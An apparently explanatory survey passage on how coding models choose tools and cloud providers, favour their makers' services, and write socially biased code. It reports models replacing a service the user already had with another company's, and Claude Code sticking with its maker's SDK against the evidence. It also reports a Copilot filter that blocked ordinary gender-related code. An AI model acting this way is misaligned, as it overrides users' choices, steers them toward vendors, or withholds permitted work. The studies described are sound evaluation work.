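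Wording also mattered. When the prompt asked which feature flag *service* to use, Fable 5 picked PostHog in all nine runs. Those runs produced nine of PostHog's 12 picks in the category. Agents may therefore appear to prefer building or buying depending on how many prompts assume a product will be used. Tests should also keep the prompt language the same, since a later Amplifying comparison found different choices in English and Chinese.

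The next table compares the top picks for individual projects.

| Decision and project | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, Next.js | Stripe 100% | Stripe 100% | Stripe 100% |
| Hosting, Next.js | Vercel 100% | Vercel 100% | Vercel 100% |
| Testing, Python | pytest 100% | pytest 100% | pytest 100% |
| Email, Next.js | Resend 71% | Resend 93% | Resend 86% |
| Database library, Next.js | Prisma 79% | Drizzle 100% | Drizzle 93% |
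| Database library, Python | SQLModel 77% | SQLModel 75% | SQLAlchemy 73% |
| Background jobs, Next.js | BullMQ 50% | Inngest 50% | Inngest 67% |
| Background jobs, Python | Celery 100% | FastAPI BackgroundTasks 44% | ARQ 45% |
| Caching, Python | Redis 93% | Custom code 50% | Custom code 54% |
| Interface components, React | shadcn/ui 77% | shadcn/ui 90% | Mantine 100% |
| Hosting, Python | Railway 75% | Railway 85% | Docker 43% |

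Each percentage comes from at most 15 responses, and some from far fewer. Inngest's 67% is four picks out of six. The agent picked Mantine in all ten usable responses, but the lower bound of the Wilson interval is still 72%. Large reversals, such as the one from Prisma to Drizzle, are therefore more convincing than small changes.

Pooling results across projects can hide changes like these. Amplifying lists shadcn/ui as still leading its category because it was the most common pick overall, with 11 of 21 picks. All 11 came from the Next.js project, while the picks in the React project had all changed to Mantine. Amazon's S3 also remained the most common pick for file storage overall, even though the top pick changed in all three projects that needed storage.

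Ong and Vikati call the earlier shifts a "recency gradient", in which newer models pick newer tools, and suggest that more recent training data is responsible. However, Amplifying's later report gives the same training cutoff, August 2025, for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A later cutoff therefore cannot explain the move from Prisma to Drizzle, which happened between these models, but a different mix of training data or different post-training could. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Fable 5's switch from SQLModel to SQLAlchemy, the older library on which SQLModel is built.

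## Testing for preference for particular companies' services

Many of the tools that models pick are commercial services. When a model keeps picking the same company's services, critics tend to claim either that it favours that company over its competitors or that it favours its own maker. These claims need different evidence. A Google model that writes Google Cloud into most programs may do so no more often than other makers' models given the same prompts. Own-provider preference means that a model picks services from its maker or an affiliate more often than unaffiliated models do, so testing for it requires running unaffiliated models too.

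Testing whether an agent favors its maker's products requires comparing it with agents from unaffiliated makers. In Ong's comparison of Codex and Claude Code, the largest gap involved a product owned by one agent's maker. That agent may pick the product unusually often, or the other may pick it unusually rarely, and comparing only those two agents can't show which.

### Which companies models favour

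Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, tested the broader claim, that models favour some companies over others. They collected 30 scenarios that call for an outside service, such as speech recognition, payment processing and cloud hosting, and found at least five services from different providers for each. From these they built 17,014 prompts covering six kinds of task:

- writing new code
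- fixing bugs
- translating a Python program into Java
- adding unit tests, which are small automatic checks
- adding a feature
- removing code that does nothing useful

The prompts for new code don't specify a service, while the other five kinds of prompt include a program that already uses one. The researchers ran each new-code prompt 20 times and each of the others five times on seven models and obtained 591,083 usable responses. The models, all now old, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, Meta's Llama-3.1-405b and DeepSeek-V2.5.

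A program identified the service from library names, web addresses and keywords, and GPT-4o labelled the code it did not recognise. Two of the researchers checked 10,000 labels and reported no errors, which is hard to believe for such a large sample. When two members of Catal's team independently labelled 400 similar pieces of code, they disagreed on 27.

To measure how concentrated a model's choices were, Zhang and colleagues used the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

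$$G=\frac{2\sum_i i\,x_i}{n\sum_i x_i}-\frac{n+1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of providers that appeared in any model's responses for the scenario, and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times the model used provider *i*, with providers ranked from least to most used. The index is 0 if the model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 if the model uses only one of many.

The index depends on how many providers are in the list. Suppose that a model uses three providers 70, 20 and 10 times. If the list has two more providers that the model never uses, the index is 0.64. If it has seven more, the index is 0.82, although the model's choices are the same. The number of providers may explain why speech recognition scored higher than translation in the study, even though Google's share was lower:

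| Scenario | Average Gini index | Most common provider |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 0.91 | Google: 79% of programs |
| Translation | 0.88 | Google: 90% |
| Weather data | 0.84 | OpenWeather: 73% |
| File storage | 0.69 | None above 50% |
| User login | 0.66 | None above 50% |

The median index over all models and scenarios was 0.80. A model can score high without favouring a company. GPT-4o scored 0.85 for marketing emails because 80% of its programs used SMTP, the standard method for sending mail, which no company owns. The pick rates are therefore more useful than the index for claims about companies.

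Google was the most common provider in 8 to 13 of the 30 scenarios, depending on the model. This is partly because Google has a suitable service for 28 of the 30, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft. In the 15 scenarios that all three companies cover, most models favoured Amazon, and Google came second. Microsoft's services appeared in less than 8% of the programs.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash used Google's services 2.4 times as often as Amazon's in these 15 scenarios. Meta's Llama-3.1 also used Google's services more than Amazon's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Gemini's preference is due to Google having made it.

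Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' choices with market shares. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market, and the models used it in more than 30% of the programs for cloud hosting. Microsoft had 23% of the market, but the models used it in only 2% of those programs. Market share is a questionable standard for Python code, however. The researchers point out that Microsoft's customers may do more of their work in other languages, such as C#.

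The wording of the prompt also makes the rates harder to interpret. The researchers asked for code that uses "open-source services", but many of the services they counted are commercial products. A model that followed the wording strictly would have avoided them. The test should be repeated without that phrase before anyone applies the percentages to ordinary requests.

### Replacing a service the user already has

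The study began when one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that controls a smart home by voice. The program used Dragonfly, an open-source framework that worked with speech recognition the researcher's organisation already had. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, which the researchers describe as a paid service. GPT-3.5-Turbo fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

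Zhang and colleagues found 11,582 such replacements among 571,057 responses, or 2%. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama-3.1 to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was highest when models translated or debugged a program, and only 0.3% when they added tests or features.

Google's services made up 14.9% of the replacements, the largest share of any company. Microsoft's services made up the largest share of those that models removed, at 11.5%, but this figure partly depends on how many prompts contained Microsoft services, so the replacement rate for each provider is a better guide. Models replaced services from Vercel in 16% of the programs that used them, and services from Nuance, a speech recognition company, in 9.7%. They never replaced Twilio or MongoDB, although each appeared in more than 4,000 cases.

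Some of the counted replacements are not clearly faults. In one published example, a user asked for a translation feature in a program that used Microsoft's text-to-speech service. GPT-3.5-Turbo returned only a translation function that used Google Cloud. Zhang and colleagues counted this as replacing Microsoft with Google, but speech and translation are different tasks, and a user could add the function to the existing program and keep both services.

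In another example, GPT-4o removed a call to Google's image analysis service from an image compression program. The original program used a score for the image's main colour to set the compression quality, which makes little sense, so removing the call was probably an improvement. GPT-4o had also written the starting programs, which the researchers did not run.

The clearest example is a translation program that used IBM's service and was missing one line of code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the whole program with one that used Google's translation and speech services. The IBM code needed a key and account details, while the new code contained neither. Models may learn to favour services that are easy to show in a short example, which would help some companies even if nobody intended it.

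People often accept such changes. Fifty participants with at least two years of relevant experience each judged two replacements, and they rated the response acceptable in 87% of their votes. The researchers conclude that the participants failed to notice, but some may have noticed and not minded. After hearing about the smart home incident, 66% considered that replacement unnecessary and 60% thought it undermined the user's right to choose.

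### Rankings and corrective prompts

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to rank a list of each scenario's providers by preference. Only 8.1% of cases showed a statistically significant positive correlation between the rankings and the models' use of the providers in code. Significance is hard to reach with short lists, so this figure probably exaggerates the disagreement. But the top choices also differed. Over the 30 scenarios, GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked 18 different providers first, but only 11 were ever its most used provider in code.

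The researchers then tried seven instructions for reducing these preferences, six of which applied to programs that already used a service. The table gives the average replacement rate across the seven models, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Added instruction | Replacement rate |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Use the service and provider named here | 10.0% |
| Do not change the service in the code | 19.9% |
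| Think step by step | 26.8% |
| Treat groups equally and avoid stereotypes | 41.3% |
| Answer from a fair and objective perspective | 43.6% |
| Answer quickly | 43.7% |

These rates are far above 2% because the researchers deliberately included many prompts that had already led to replacements. Naming the service worked best to prevent replacements, and a simple instruction not to change it also helped, but general appeals to fairness did not.

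Asking for fairness may not be the reason models replaced more services, because the instruction to answer quickly had the same apparent effect and has nothing to do with fairness. Some other difference between the original runs and the new ones may have raised all three rates. In that case, the two successful instructions may have worked better than they appear to in the table.

For new code, the only instruction that clearly helped was to write five programs with different services. It lowered the average Gini index from 0.86 to 0.76, but the user then has to read five programs and choose one.

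### Comparing a maker's models with unaffiliated ones

Catal and colleagues tested the narrower claim that models favour their own makers' services. They call this vertical integration bias, after the economists' term for a company's ownership of several stages of production. Their test, VIBench, covers ten models from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. The baseline comes from three models whose makers have no services in the test: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast.

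For model *m* and scenario *s*, the estimator subtracts the unaffiliated models' pick rate for the maker's services from the model's own. It then averages the differences over the scenarios:

$$\delta_{m,s}=\hat p_{m,s}-\hat p_{\text{control},s},\qquad \text{VIB}_m=\sum_s\frac{n_{m,s}}{\sum_r n_{m,r}}\,\delta_{m,s}$$

Here *n<sub>m,s</sub>* is the number of outputs from the model in that scenario, so scenarios with more outputs get more weight. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, used Google's services in 47.0% of its single responses. The rates for the three unaffiliated models were 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%, or 28.2% on average, so the estimate is 18.8 percentage points. Compared with Mistral alone, it would be about 13 points, and compared with Grok alone, about 28.

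The direct test had 15,600 single responses, from 13 models that each did 80 subtasks five times in each of three prompt formats. The agent test had 2,000 runs, in which ten of the models built small projects of ten Python files each, using OpenCode, an open-source harness that works with many companies' models. Catal and colleagues compared the two tests using the four files in each project that do the same jobs as the direct subtasks.

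The table gives the estimates in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Model | Maker | Single responses | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 (13.9 to 23.5) | +39.2 (33.7 to 44.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 (−8.5 to −0.4) | +16.3 (11.0 to 21.7) |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 (−2.8 to 3.8) | +6.9 (2.5 to 11.1) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 (4.5 to 11.4) | +18.2 (13.6 to 22.6) |
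| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.1) | +30.8 (24.8 to 36.8) |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 (−17.3 to −10.3) | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 (1.9 to 4.1) | +2.4 (0.3 to 4.6) |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 (1.4 to 3.8) | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.6) | +3.3 (0.8 to 5.9) |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 (1.6 to 4.6) | Not tested |

In single responses, six of the ten models significantly favoured their makers' services. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus showed no clear preference, and the other two used their makers' services significantly less than the unaffiliated models did. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite picked Amazon's services in 12% of responses and Google's in 45%.

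A statistically significant preference can also be too small for most users to notice. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small picked IBM in 3.2% of single responses, compared with about 0.2% for the unaffiliated models, but it picked Google in 41.7%. Claiming that the model steers developers to IBM would be misleading without these numbers.

The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow because they do not treat each scenario as a unit. This matters little for the 39-point gap but more for the small ones. The OpenAI results also depend on what counts as an affiliate. Catal and colleagues include Microsoft's Azure services because of the two companies' partnership, which changed during the study. Counting only OpenAI's own services could change the results.

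### Agent runs and unrelated files

All seven affiliated models in the agent test significantly favoured their makers' services, and the gap was larger than in single responses for all but IBM's. Part of the increase could come from the mix of prompts, because the single responses included fill-in-the-middle prompts and the agent runs did not. Comparing the same format avoids this problem:

| Model | Plain language, single | Plain language, agent | List of services, single | List of services, agent |
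|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +30.9 | +39.3 | −3.5 | +39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.7 | +13.1 | −10.7 | +19.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.9 | +5.3 | −2.4 | +8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +1.0 | +22.8 | +9.1 | +13.5 |
| Nova Pro | +4.9 | +51.0 | +16.8 | +10.6 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | +0.5 | +0.8 | +7.3 | +4.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +6.5 |

With plain-language prompts, the gap still grew for most models, but by very different amounts. It rose by 8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 46 for Nova Pro. The cause is unknown, but models may be more likely to settle on one company's platform when asked for a whole project than when asked for a single function.

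Catal and colleagues repeated the agent test in a second harness, OpenAI's Agents SDK (software development kit, a set of code for building on a company's product). The gaps remained positive for the Google, OpenAI and Amazon models, from 8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps for the IBM and Alibaba models almost disappeared, at +0.2 and −0.9, so the evidence of amplification is much weaker for them.

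The order in which services were listed strongly affected agents' choices. In a test with four of the models, agents used services from their model's maker in 67% of files when those services were listed first and in 30% when they were listed last. The main test shuffled the order. In single responses, order had no clear effect on average, but only because its effect differed between models. Listing the maker's services first raised their rate of use by 20 points for the IBM model and lowered it by 23 points for Nova Pro.

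When the list left out the makers' services, these models used those services in only 0.7% of cases, although the prompt allowed any suitable provider. The preference was therefore easy to override, at least when the prompt named several alternatives.

The researchers also tested whether an early choice carries over to unrelated work. In the messaging scenario, for example, the first file publishes an event, and four later files summarise results, check text for unsafe content, translate messages and store records. Each later file could use a different company's service. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google's average share in the later files was 90.3%. The table gives the results for all seven models.

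| Model | First file uses the maker's services | Maker's share in the later files of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.6% of runs | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.3% | 58.8% |
| Nova Pro | 56.5% | 66.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 4.3% | 14.3% |

The Qwen figure comes from only nine runs and the Granite figure from seven. A bigger problem is that these shares have no baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 71% of the core files, so it would probably have used them in many of the later files whatever the first one contained. To show that the first choice mattered, a tester would need Google's share in the later files of runs that began with another company's service. Runs in which unaffiliated models began with a Google service would show whether the pattern is related to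 the model's maker.

Catal and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as "evidence of intent, causal self-preferencing, or an internal model mechanism". For instance, a model's training data may contain more examples of its maker's services even though nobody wanted to promote them.

### Claude Code and the bare model

VIBench didn't test any Anthropic models or any coding agents built by the models' own makers. *The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 post in the newsletter Free Systems, covers both. It grew out of a class project in which Claude Code wrote a program that consulted five companies' models and always made Claude the chairman. Three studies then tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex.

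The first study tested whether the agents grade their own company's code more generously. Each agent reviewed 25 pieces of Python code, each randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. The experimenters found no meaningful evidence of favouritism. Claude gave about the same grades to code labelled as Claude's and code labelled as Codex's. Codex graded code labelled as its own slightly higher than code labelled as Claude's, and both agents gave the highest grades to code labelled as human.

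In the second study, the agents had to add an AI feature, such as summarising text, to 25 existing programs that did not yet use any company's AI model. The choice was between Anthropic's SDK and OpenAI's. When the prompt listed no options, Claude Code chose Anthropic's in more than 80% of runs and Codex chose OpenAI's in nearly all.

The experimenters then described the competitor's kit as faster and better documented, and invented test results to support the claim. Codex mostly switched to Anthropic's kit, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's in 88% of runs. When the experimenters gave the same tasks to Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code, it chose Anthropic's kit in only 16% of runs. Without the invented results, it chose Anthropic's kit in 22% of runs and OpenAI's in most of the others.

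The post gives no confidence intervals, but chance is unlikely to explain a 72-point gap. Each condition had 25 tasks, each run five times. Even if the five runs of a task always agreed, leaving only 25 independent results per condition, the margin of error would be only about 19 points.

The third study gave the agents 30 situations that needed a judge, such as an election to certify or a contract dispute to settle, and asked them to appoint AI models to the role. When given no list of candidates, both agents nearly always appointed their own company's model. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Opus 4.6 still appointed Claude 92% of the time in Claude Code, but only 7% of the time through the bare API.

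The experimenters attribute the difference to Claude Code's harness, particularly a skill called `claude-api`. The skill's description specifies when to load instructions for working with Anthropic's SDK. It contains no instruction to prefer that SDK, but in one run the model's written reasoning cited the description as a reason to use Claude. The model also wrote that the test results seemed "designed to push toward OpenAI", and they were. Ignoring invented evidence is not in itself a fault, but the model without the harness did not ignore it.

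One reasoning trace is weak evidence for the role of a single skill. Claude Code also adds a long system prompt and many tools, and the comparison removed all of them at once. A better test would delete only the skill's description and keep the rest. It would also help to run another company's model in Claude Code, and to run GPT-5.3 without Codex, which the post does not report.

*The Quiet Bundling* concludes that Claude Code's recommendations come from the harness and not really from the model. This fits its results for Opus 4.6, but it should not be extended to all agents, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova Pro strongly favoured their makers' services in OpenCode, which no cloud company controls. A model can therefore favour its maker's services without running in its maker's harness, even if the harness produced most of the preference seen in Claude Code.

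The two sets of experiments also measured different choices. VIBench mostly concerns cloud services such as storage and translation, while *The Quiet Bundling* concerns which company's AI model a program should use. Running Opus 4.6 on both kinds of task in Claude Code, in OpenCode and through the bare API would show how far the findings overlap. Until someone does this, VIBench provides no direct evidence about Claude, and the 88% figure doesn't show whether Claude Code favours particular cloud companies.

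### When the agent comes with a platform

Some agents now have their maker's hosting built in. Dots are personal agents that OpenAI introduced shortly before October 6, 2026, to carry out ongoing tasks in a user's connected applications. In *What Dots Actually Choose*, Amplifying reports that when Dots build apps, they default to OpenAI's own platform, which runs on Cloudflare, instead of separate outside services.

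The platform, ChatGPT Sites, creates, hosts and shares websites and small web applications from a description (Sood, 2026, *Building websites with ChatGPT just got faster and more collaborative*). OpenAI says people made more than 5 million sites in the first three months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив у ChatGPT Sites*. A default to this platform could therefore affect many people who never compare hosting companies.

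Calling the default a bias requires a standard of comparison. If an agent has a working tool for publishing to one platform and none for the others, its choice reflects the tools it has. A fair test of preference would give the agent equal access to several hosts. For users, however, testing the product as OpenAI supplies it may be more useful, because that product determines where the app is hosted.

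### Ordinary bundling or lock-in?

Companies have long designed their products to work together, and *The Quiet Bundling* calls it "entirely natural" for a company's agent to favour its own tools. The company can test its agent with its own services and keep the instructions up to date. Someone who uses one company for messaging, translation and storage has one account and one bill, so using the same company in later files can be good engineering.

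Bundling can also give the user a finished product. Amplifying gave the same app prompt to Dots and to Muse, Meta's agent. Dots published the app through ChatGPT Sites. Muse built apps that ran locally and tried to make them public through tunnels, which are temporary connections from the internet to a local computer. In Amplifying's separate tests of Muse, it did not finish making the apps public. A person who just wants a page for a club would probably prefer the bundled result.

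The main objection is vendor lock-in, which means depending so heavily on one company's products that leaving becomes expensive. Catal and colleagues cite earlier research that traces it to interfaces that only one company uses, incompatible services and software that is hard to move. According to Zhang and colleagues, switching from Microsoft's cloud to Google's can involve new libraries, new login procedures, different security settings and perhaps a new contract.

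Developers have always faced these costs, but they could consider them before choosing. A coding agent can make the choice before the developer knows there is one. The developer may ask for a feature without mentioning a company, and the agent's choice then looks like technical judgement. *The Quiet Bundling* adds that users and regulators may find the preference hard to override if the harness maintains it against contrary evidence. It warns that this could lead to closed ecosystems in which each company's agent uses only that company's AI models, though it does not yet take a strong view on the right response.

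None of these studies measured lock-in, meaning how hard it would be to move a project to another company's services. VIBench uses the term "cascade lock-in" for the repeated choice of one company within a project, but such a project can still be easy to move. If every call to the storage service goes through one short file, a programmer may have to change only that file. Moving will be harder when the calls are scattered over fifty files, even if the project uses several companies.

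Testers could directly measure whether a model's preference for its own company's services makes projects harder to move to another provider. They would ask programmers, or another agent, to move finished projects, and record how many files had to change, how long the move took and whether the program still passed its tests. They would then compare the results for projects written by models affiliated with the original provider and by unaffiliated models.

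For a hosted platform, the test also has to cover whether owners can move their data and web address. ChatGPT Sites lets owners connect their own domain, so the address could stay the same after a move. It also lets ChatGPT inspect a site's database, but an owner who wants to leave would find it more useful to export the data, along with code that runs on another company's servers.

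## Testing what generated code assumes about people

A model also makes choices about people when it writes code, such as which genders a sign-up form offers or whether a function that ranks job applicants uses their age. The usual standard for these choices is equal treatment. Most researchers have tested functions that evaluate people, because a program can check such functions. There is much less evidence about forms.

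### Early probes and a filter

In 2021, Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published a paper on Codex, the model behind the original GitHub Copilot. VentureBeat reported their finding that Codex completed the line `def race(x):` with code that assumed a small number of mutually exclusive races, most commonly "White", followed by "Black" and "Other". In code comments prompted with "Islam", Codex used words such as "terrorist" and "violent" more often than in comments prompted with other religions.

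Given the line `def race(x):`, Codex assumed that there are a set number of races and that a person can have only one, though the line specifies neither. A program built on these assumptions could not accurately record someone with parents of different races.

A developer with access to the Copilot preview ran a similar test in *Mining Cultural Structure From Copilot*, prompting it to write form fields for personal information. The idea came from a remark by the historian Yuval Noah Harari that a form with only "male" and "female" forces people to pick one. Copilot wrote fields for ethnicity and political beliefs, but prompts phrased like "A field for entering a user's gender" produced nothing. The developer suspected that someone had deliberately blocked these prompts but could not be sure. The test was informal and reports selected responses, so it does not show how often Copilot responds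 in these ways.

In a later discussion on GitHub's site, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users also reported that Copilot stopped making suggestions in code that contained words such as "gender" or "sex". One user worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary product data. Several believed that GitHub had a list of banned words, but GitHub did not confirm this in the discussion.

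If there was such a filter, it changed what users saw but not necessarily what the model would have written. Suppose a model nearly always completes a gender field with two options, and a filter then removes every suggestion containing the word "gender". A tester who counts only the visible forms will find no two-option fields and may wrongly conclude that the default is gone. An empty response should therefore count as blocked, like a refusal. The tester can also request a related field that avoids the banned word, such as a form of address. If the code offers only "Mr" and "Mrs", the two-gender assumption probably remains.

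### Swapping one attribute at a time

Most later researchers use some version of this test:

1. Ask the model for a function that makes a decision about a person, and list the facts that the function may use. The prompt leaves open which of them matter.
2. Make a set of test people.
3. Copy each person and change one attribute, such as age, while keeping everything else the same.
4. Run the function on the original and the copy.
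5. If the output changes, count the function as biased for that attribute.
6. Repeat this for many generated functions and calculate the share that are biased.

In symbols, a function *f* is biased for an attribute if two of its values, *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>, give different results for a person whose other details, *x*, stay the same:

$$f(x,v_1)\neq f(x,v_2)$$

Suppose that a prompt asks which employees can attend a training course and lets the function use their performance rating, years at the company, age and sex. A model might write this (the example is invented):

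```python
def can_attend(performance, years, age, sex):
    score = 0
    if performance >= 4:
        score += 2
    if years >= 1:
        score += 1
    if 25 <= age <= 45:
        score += 1
    return score >= 3
```

The table shows what happens to four employees at two different ages.

| Employee | Performance | Years | Result at age 30 | Result at age 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
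| B | 5 | 0 | Yes | No |
| C | 3 | 6 | No | No |
| D | 2 | 0 | No | No |

Changing age alters the result only for employee B, a strong performer who has just joined, but this is enough to count the function as biased by age. Changing anyone's sex has no effect, because the function takes sex as an input but never uses it.

The test can easily miss this bias. Without employee B, or with ages of 30 and 40 instead of 30 and 55, no output would change. The test people therefore need to cover many combinations of values, including borderline cases. The share of biased functions also doesn't show how many people are affected. If half of a model's functions are biased by age, each may still treat most people the same at any age.

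### Prompts that ask for prejudice

One of the first systematic studies judged generated code without running it. In *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave three families of models prompts containing two complete functions, one for finding bad cars and one for finding delicious apples, and the first line of a third, such as `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`. In one example, the model InCoder completed this function with code that selected Hispanic people. They made 392 such prompts from eight attributes and negative, positive and comparative adjectives, and sampled ten completions of each. They trained a classifier on human labels to recognise biased code.

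They used three scores:

- The Code Bias Score is the share of completions that the classifier marks as biased.
- The UnFairness Score compares two groups, such as men and women. If *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of biased code that single out each group, the score is (*f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>) / max(*f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub>).
- The standard deviation measures how unevenly the biased code is spread over all the groups it mentions. It is 0 if every group appears equally often.

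The Code Bias Score ranged from 9% for the smallest version of CodeGen to 83% for Codex. With one list of negative adjectives, the larger InCoder model had an UnFairness Score of 0.65 for gender, so for every 100 biased functions that singled out men, about 35 singled out women. For ethnicity, the score was −0.24 with one list of negative adjectives, meaning that the code singled out Black people more often than white people, and 0.66 with another, meaning the reverse.

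These prompts show what models will write when someone leads them toward prejudice. They provide little evidence about defaults, because there is almost no unbiased way to complete a function called `find_disgusting_people` that takes a person's ethnicity. The car and apple functions also compare an attribute with a fixed value, so a model that continues the pattern will name an ethnic group. Liu and colleagues found more bias in larger models, but this may be partly because larger models follow the pattern better. Codex scored about as high with positive adjectives as with negative ones, which fits this explanation.

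### More realistic requests

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, made the same criticism and used plainer requests. Their 334 tasks concern income, employability and health insurance, and each prompt lists attributes that the function may use. A program parsed each generated function, built test cases and ran the swap test. People judged the functions that the program could not classify.

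The five models were GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude-instant-1 and PaLM-2-CodeChat-bison. Between 13.47% and 49.10% of their functions showed gender bias, depending on the model. In one example, GPT-4 wrote an employability function that favoured candidates aged 30 to 50.

Huang and colleagues also measured how consistently bias appears when a model answers the same prompt *K* times. One score counts the prompts with at least one biased answer, and another counts those where all *K* answers are biased. For GPT-4-turbo, 52.10% of tasks produced a function biased by age in a single run, and 84.13% did so at least once in five runs. If the runs had been independent, the five-run figure would have been about 97%. Some tasks therefore led to age bias much more reliably than others.

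The overall bias figures are harder to interpret than those for gender because the list of sensitive attributes includes education and occupation. A function that assesses employability therefore counts as biased if it gives credit for a relevant degree. By this standard, 59.88% of GPT-4's functions had at least one bias.

The researchers then tried five ways of prompting for less biased code. One was a plain instruction (zero-shot), one added a single example, one added several examples, and two asked the model to reason step by step. The plain instruction lowered GPT-4's overall rate to 36.23%. When they also gave GPT-4 the results of the swap tests and asked it to correct the code, the rate fell to 10.48%, and the lowest rate they highlight after such feedback is 4.79%. GPT-4 could therefore remove a bias once someone had pointed it out. But the feedback came from the same kind of test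 that measured the improvement, and a model can pass that test by deleting the attribute.

### Solar

*Bias Unveiled* (Ling, Rabbi and colleagues, AAAI 2025) introduces a test system called Solar. Each of its 343 tasks gives the model a Python class describing a person, and the model must write one method, such as `suitable_for_journalist`. The class lists seven demographic attributes, including age, race, gender and religion, along with facts related to the task. Solar then creates an instance of the class for every combination of the listed values and checks whether changing one sensitive attribute changes what the method returns.

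In the paper's main example, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a condition that accepted journalism graduates unless they were transgender. Solar could detect this bias because it has five values for gender. A benchmark with only "male" and "female" would have missed it, so a tester's assumptions about people can hide a bias.

Solar also marks some attributes as related to a task. For example, age can be relevant to a licence, and employment status to a social benefit. This is fairer than using a single list of forbidden attributes for every task.

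The journalism prompt is neutral in tone but has a different weakness. The only degrees it lists are journalism and communication, and the only levels of communication skills are high and very high, so everyone it describes is already a plausible journalist. A model asked to write a condition that selects suitable people has little besides demographic attributes to exclude anyone by. If many of the tasks have this form, the measured rates will be higher than they would be for a realistic mix of applicants.

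Each model wrote five programs per task. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, give the results by attribute as a share of the programs that ran:

| Model | Any attribute | Age | Gender | Race | Employment status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.6% | 31.3% | 20.9% | 19.4% | 33.2% |
| codechat-bison | 40.1% | 21.8% | 14.7% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% | 14.7% | 5.3% | 4.3% | 22.7% |
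| CodeLlama-70B | 28.3% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% | 17.5% |

The overall bias rates in the first column are misleading on their own. Claude 3 Haiku was biased more often overall than CodeLlama but less often by gender and race, and much of its total came from employment status. When the models used race at all, GPT-3.5-turbo tended to favour Black people, codechat-bison white people and CodeLlama Asian people.

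Asking these models to be fair often made the results worse. When Rabbi and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" and an instruction to consider fairness, GPT-3.5-turbo's rate rose from 60.6% to 72.7% and codechat-bison's from 40.1% to 55.5%. CodeLlama's fell slightly. The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning brings out stereotypes the model has learned. This is plausible, but the counts alone can't confirm it.

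Some of the paper's other numbers look wrong. All eight bias rates for Claude 3 Haiku under this instruction are identical to its rates without the instruction in a separate temperature test, so the row may be a copying error. Two of the temperature test's figures for codechat-bison at temperature 0.4 cannot both be right, because 27.0% of its programs are listed as biased by age but only 21.8% as biased by any attribute. The paper's broad conclusion that temperature affects models differently may still hold, but the individual figures need checking against the published data.

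### Tests from 2025 and 2026

All the models in the Liu, Huang and Solar studies have been superseded, so the rates in those studies should not be used to describe current models. More recent work covers newer models, but not yet the leading ones of autumn 2026.

*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on functions for hiring, college admission and medical treatment. Most models favoured college applicants whose parents had a high income or a PhD. These attributes receive less attention than race and gender, and developers may be less likely to notice them in a scoring rule.

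Du and colleagues also asked models to write unit tests, which contain made-up people. When the task was to create a test case for someone at high risk of HIV, models often made the person a Black man. An assumption like this could enter a project even if the main program treats everyone equally. They report that all models showed more bias in unit tests than in functions, but their scores show the opposite for two of the 11, Mistral-7B and CodeGemma-7B. The two kinds of task also cover different subjects, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

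Their main measure, FairScore, combines the share of responses that leave out sensitive attributes, *R*, with how evenly the remaining responses treat different groups, *E*:

$$\text{FairScore}=R+E-RE$$

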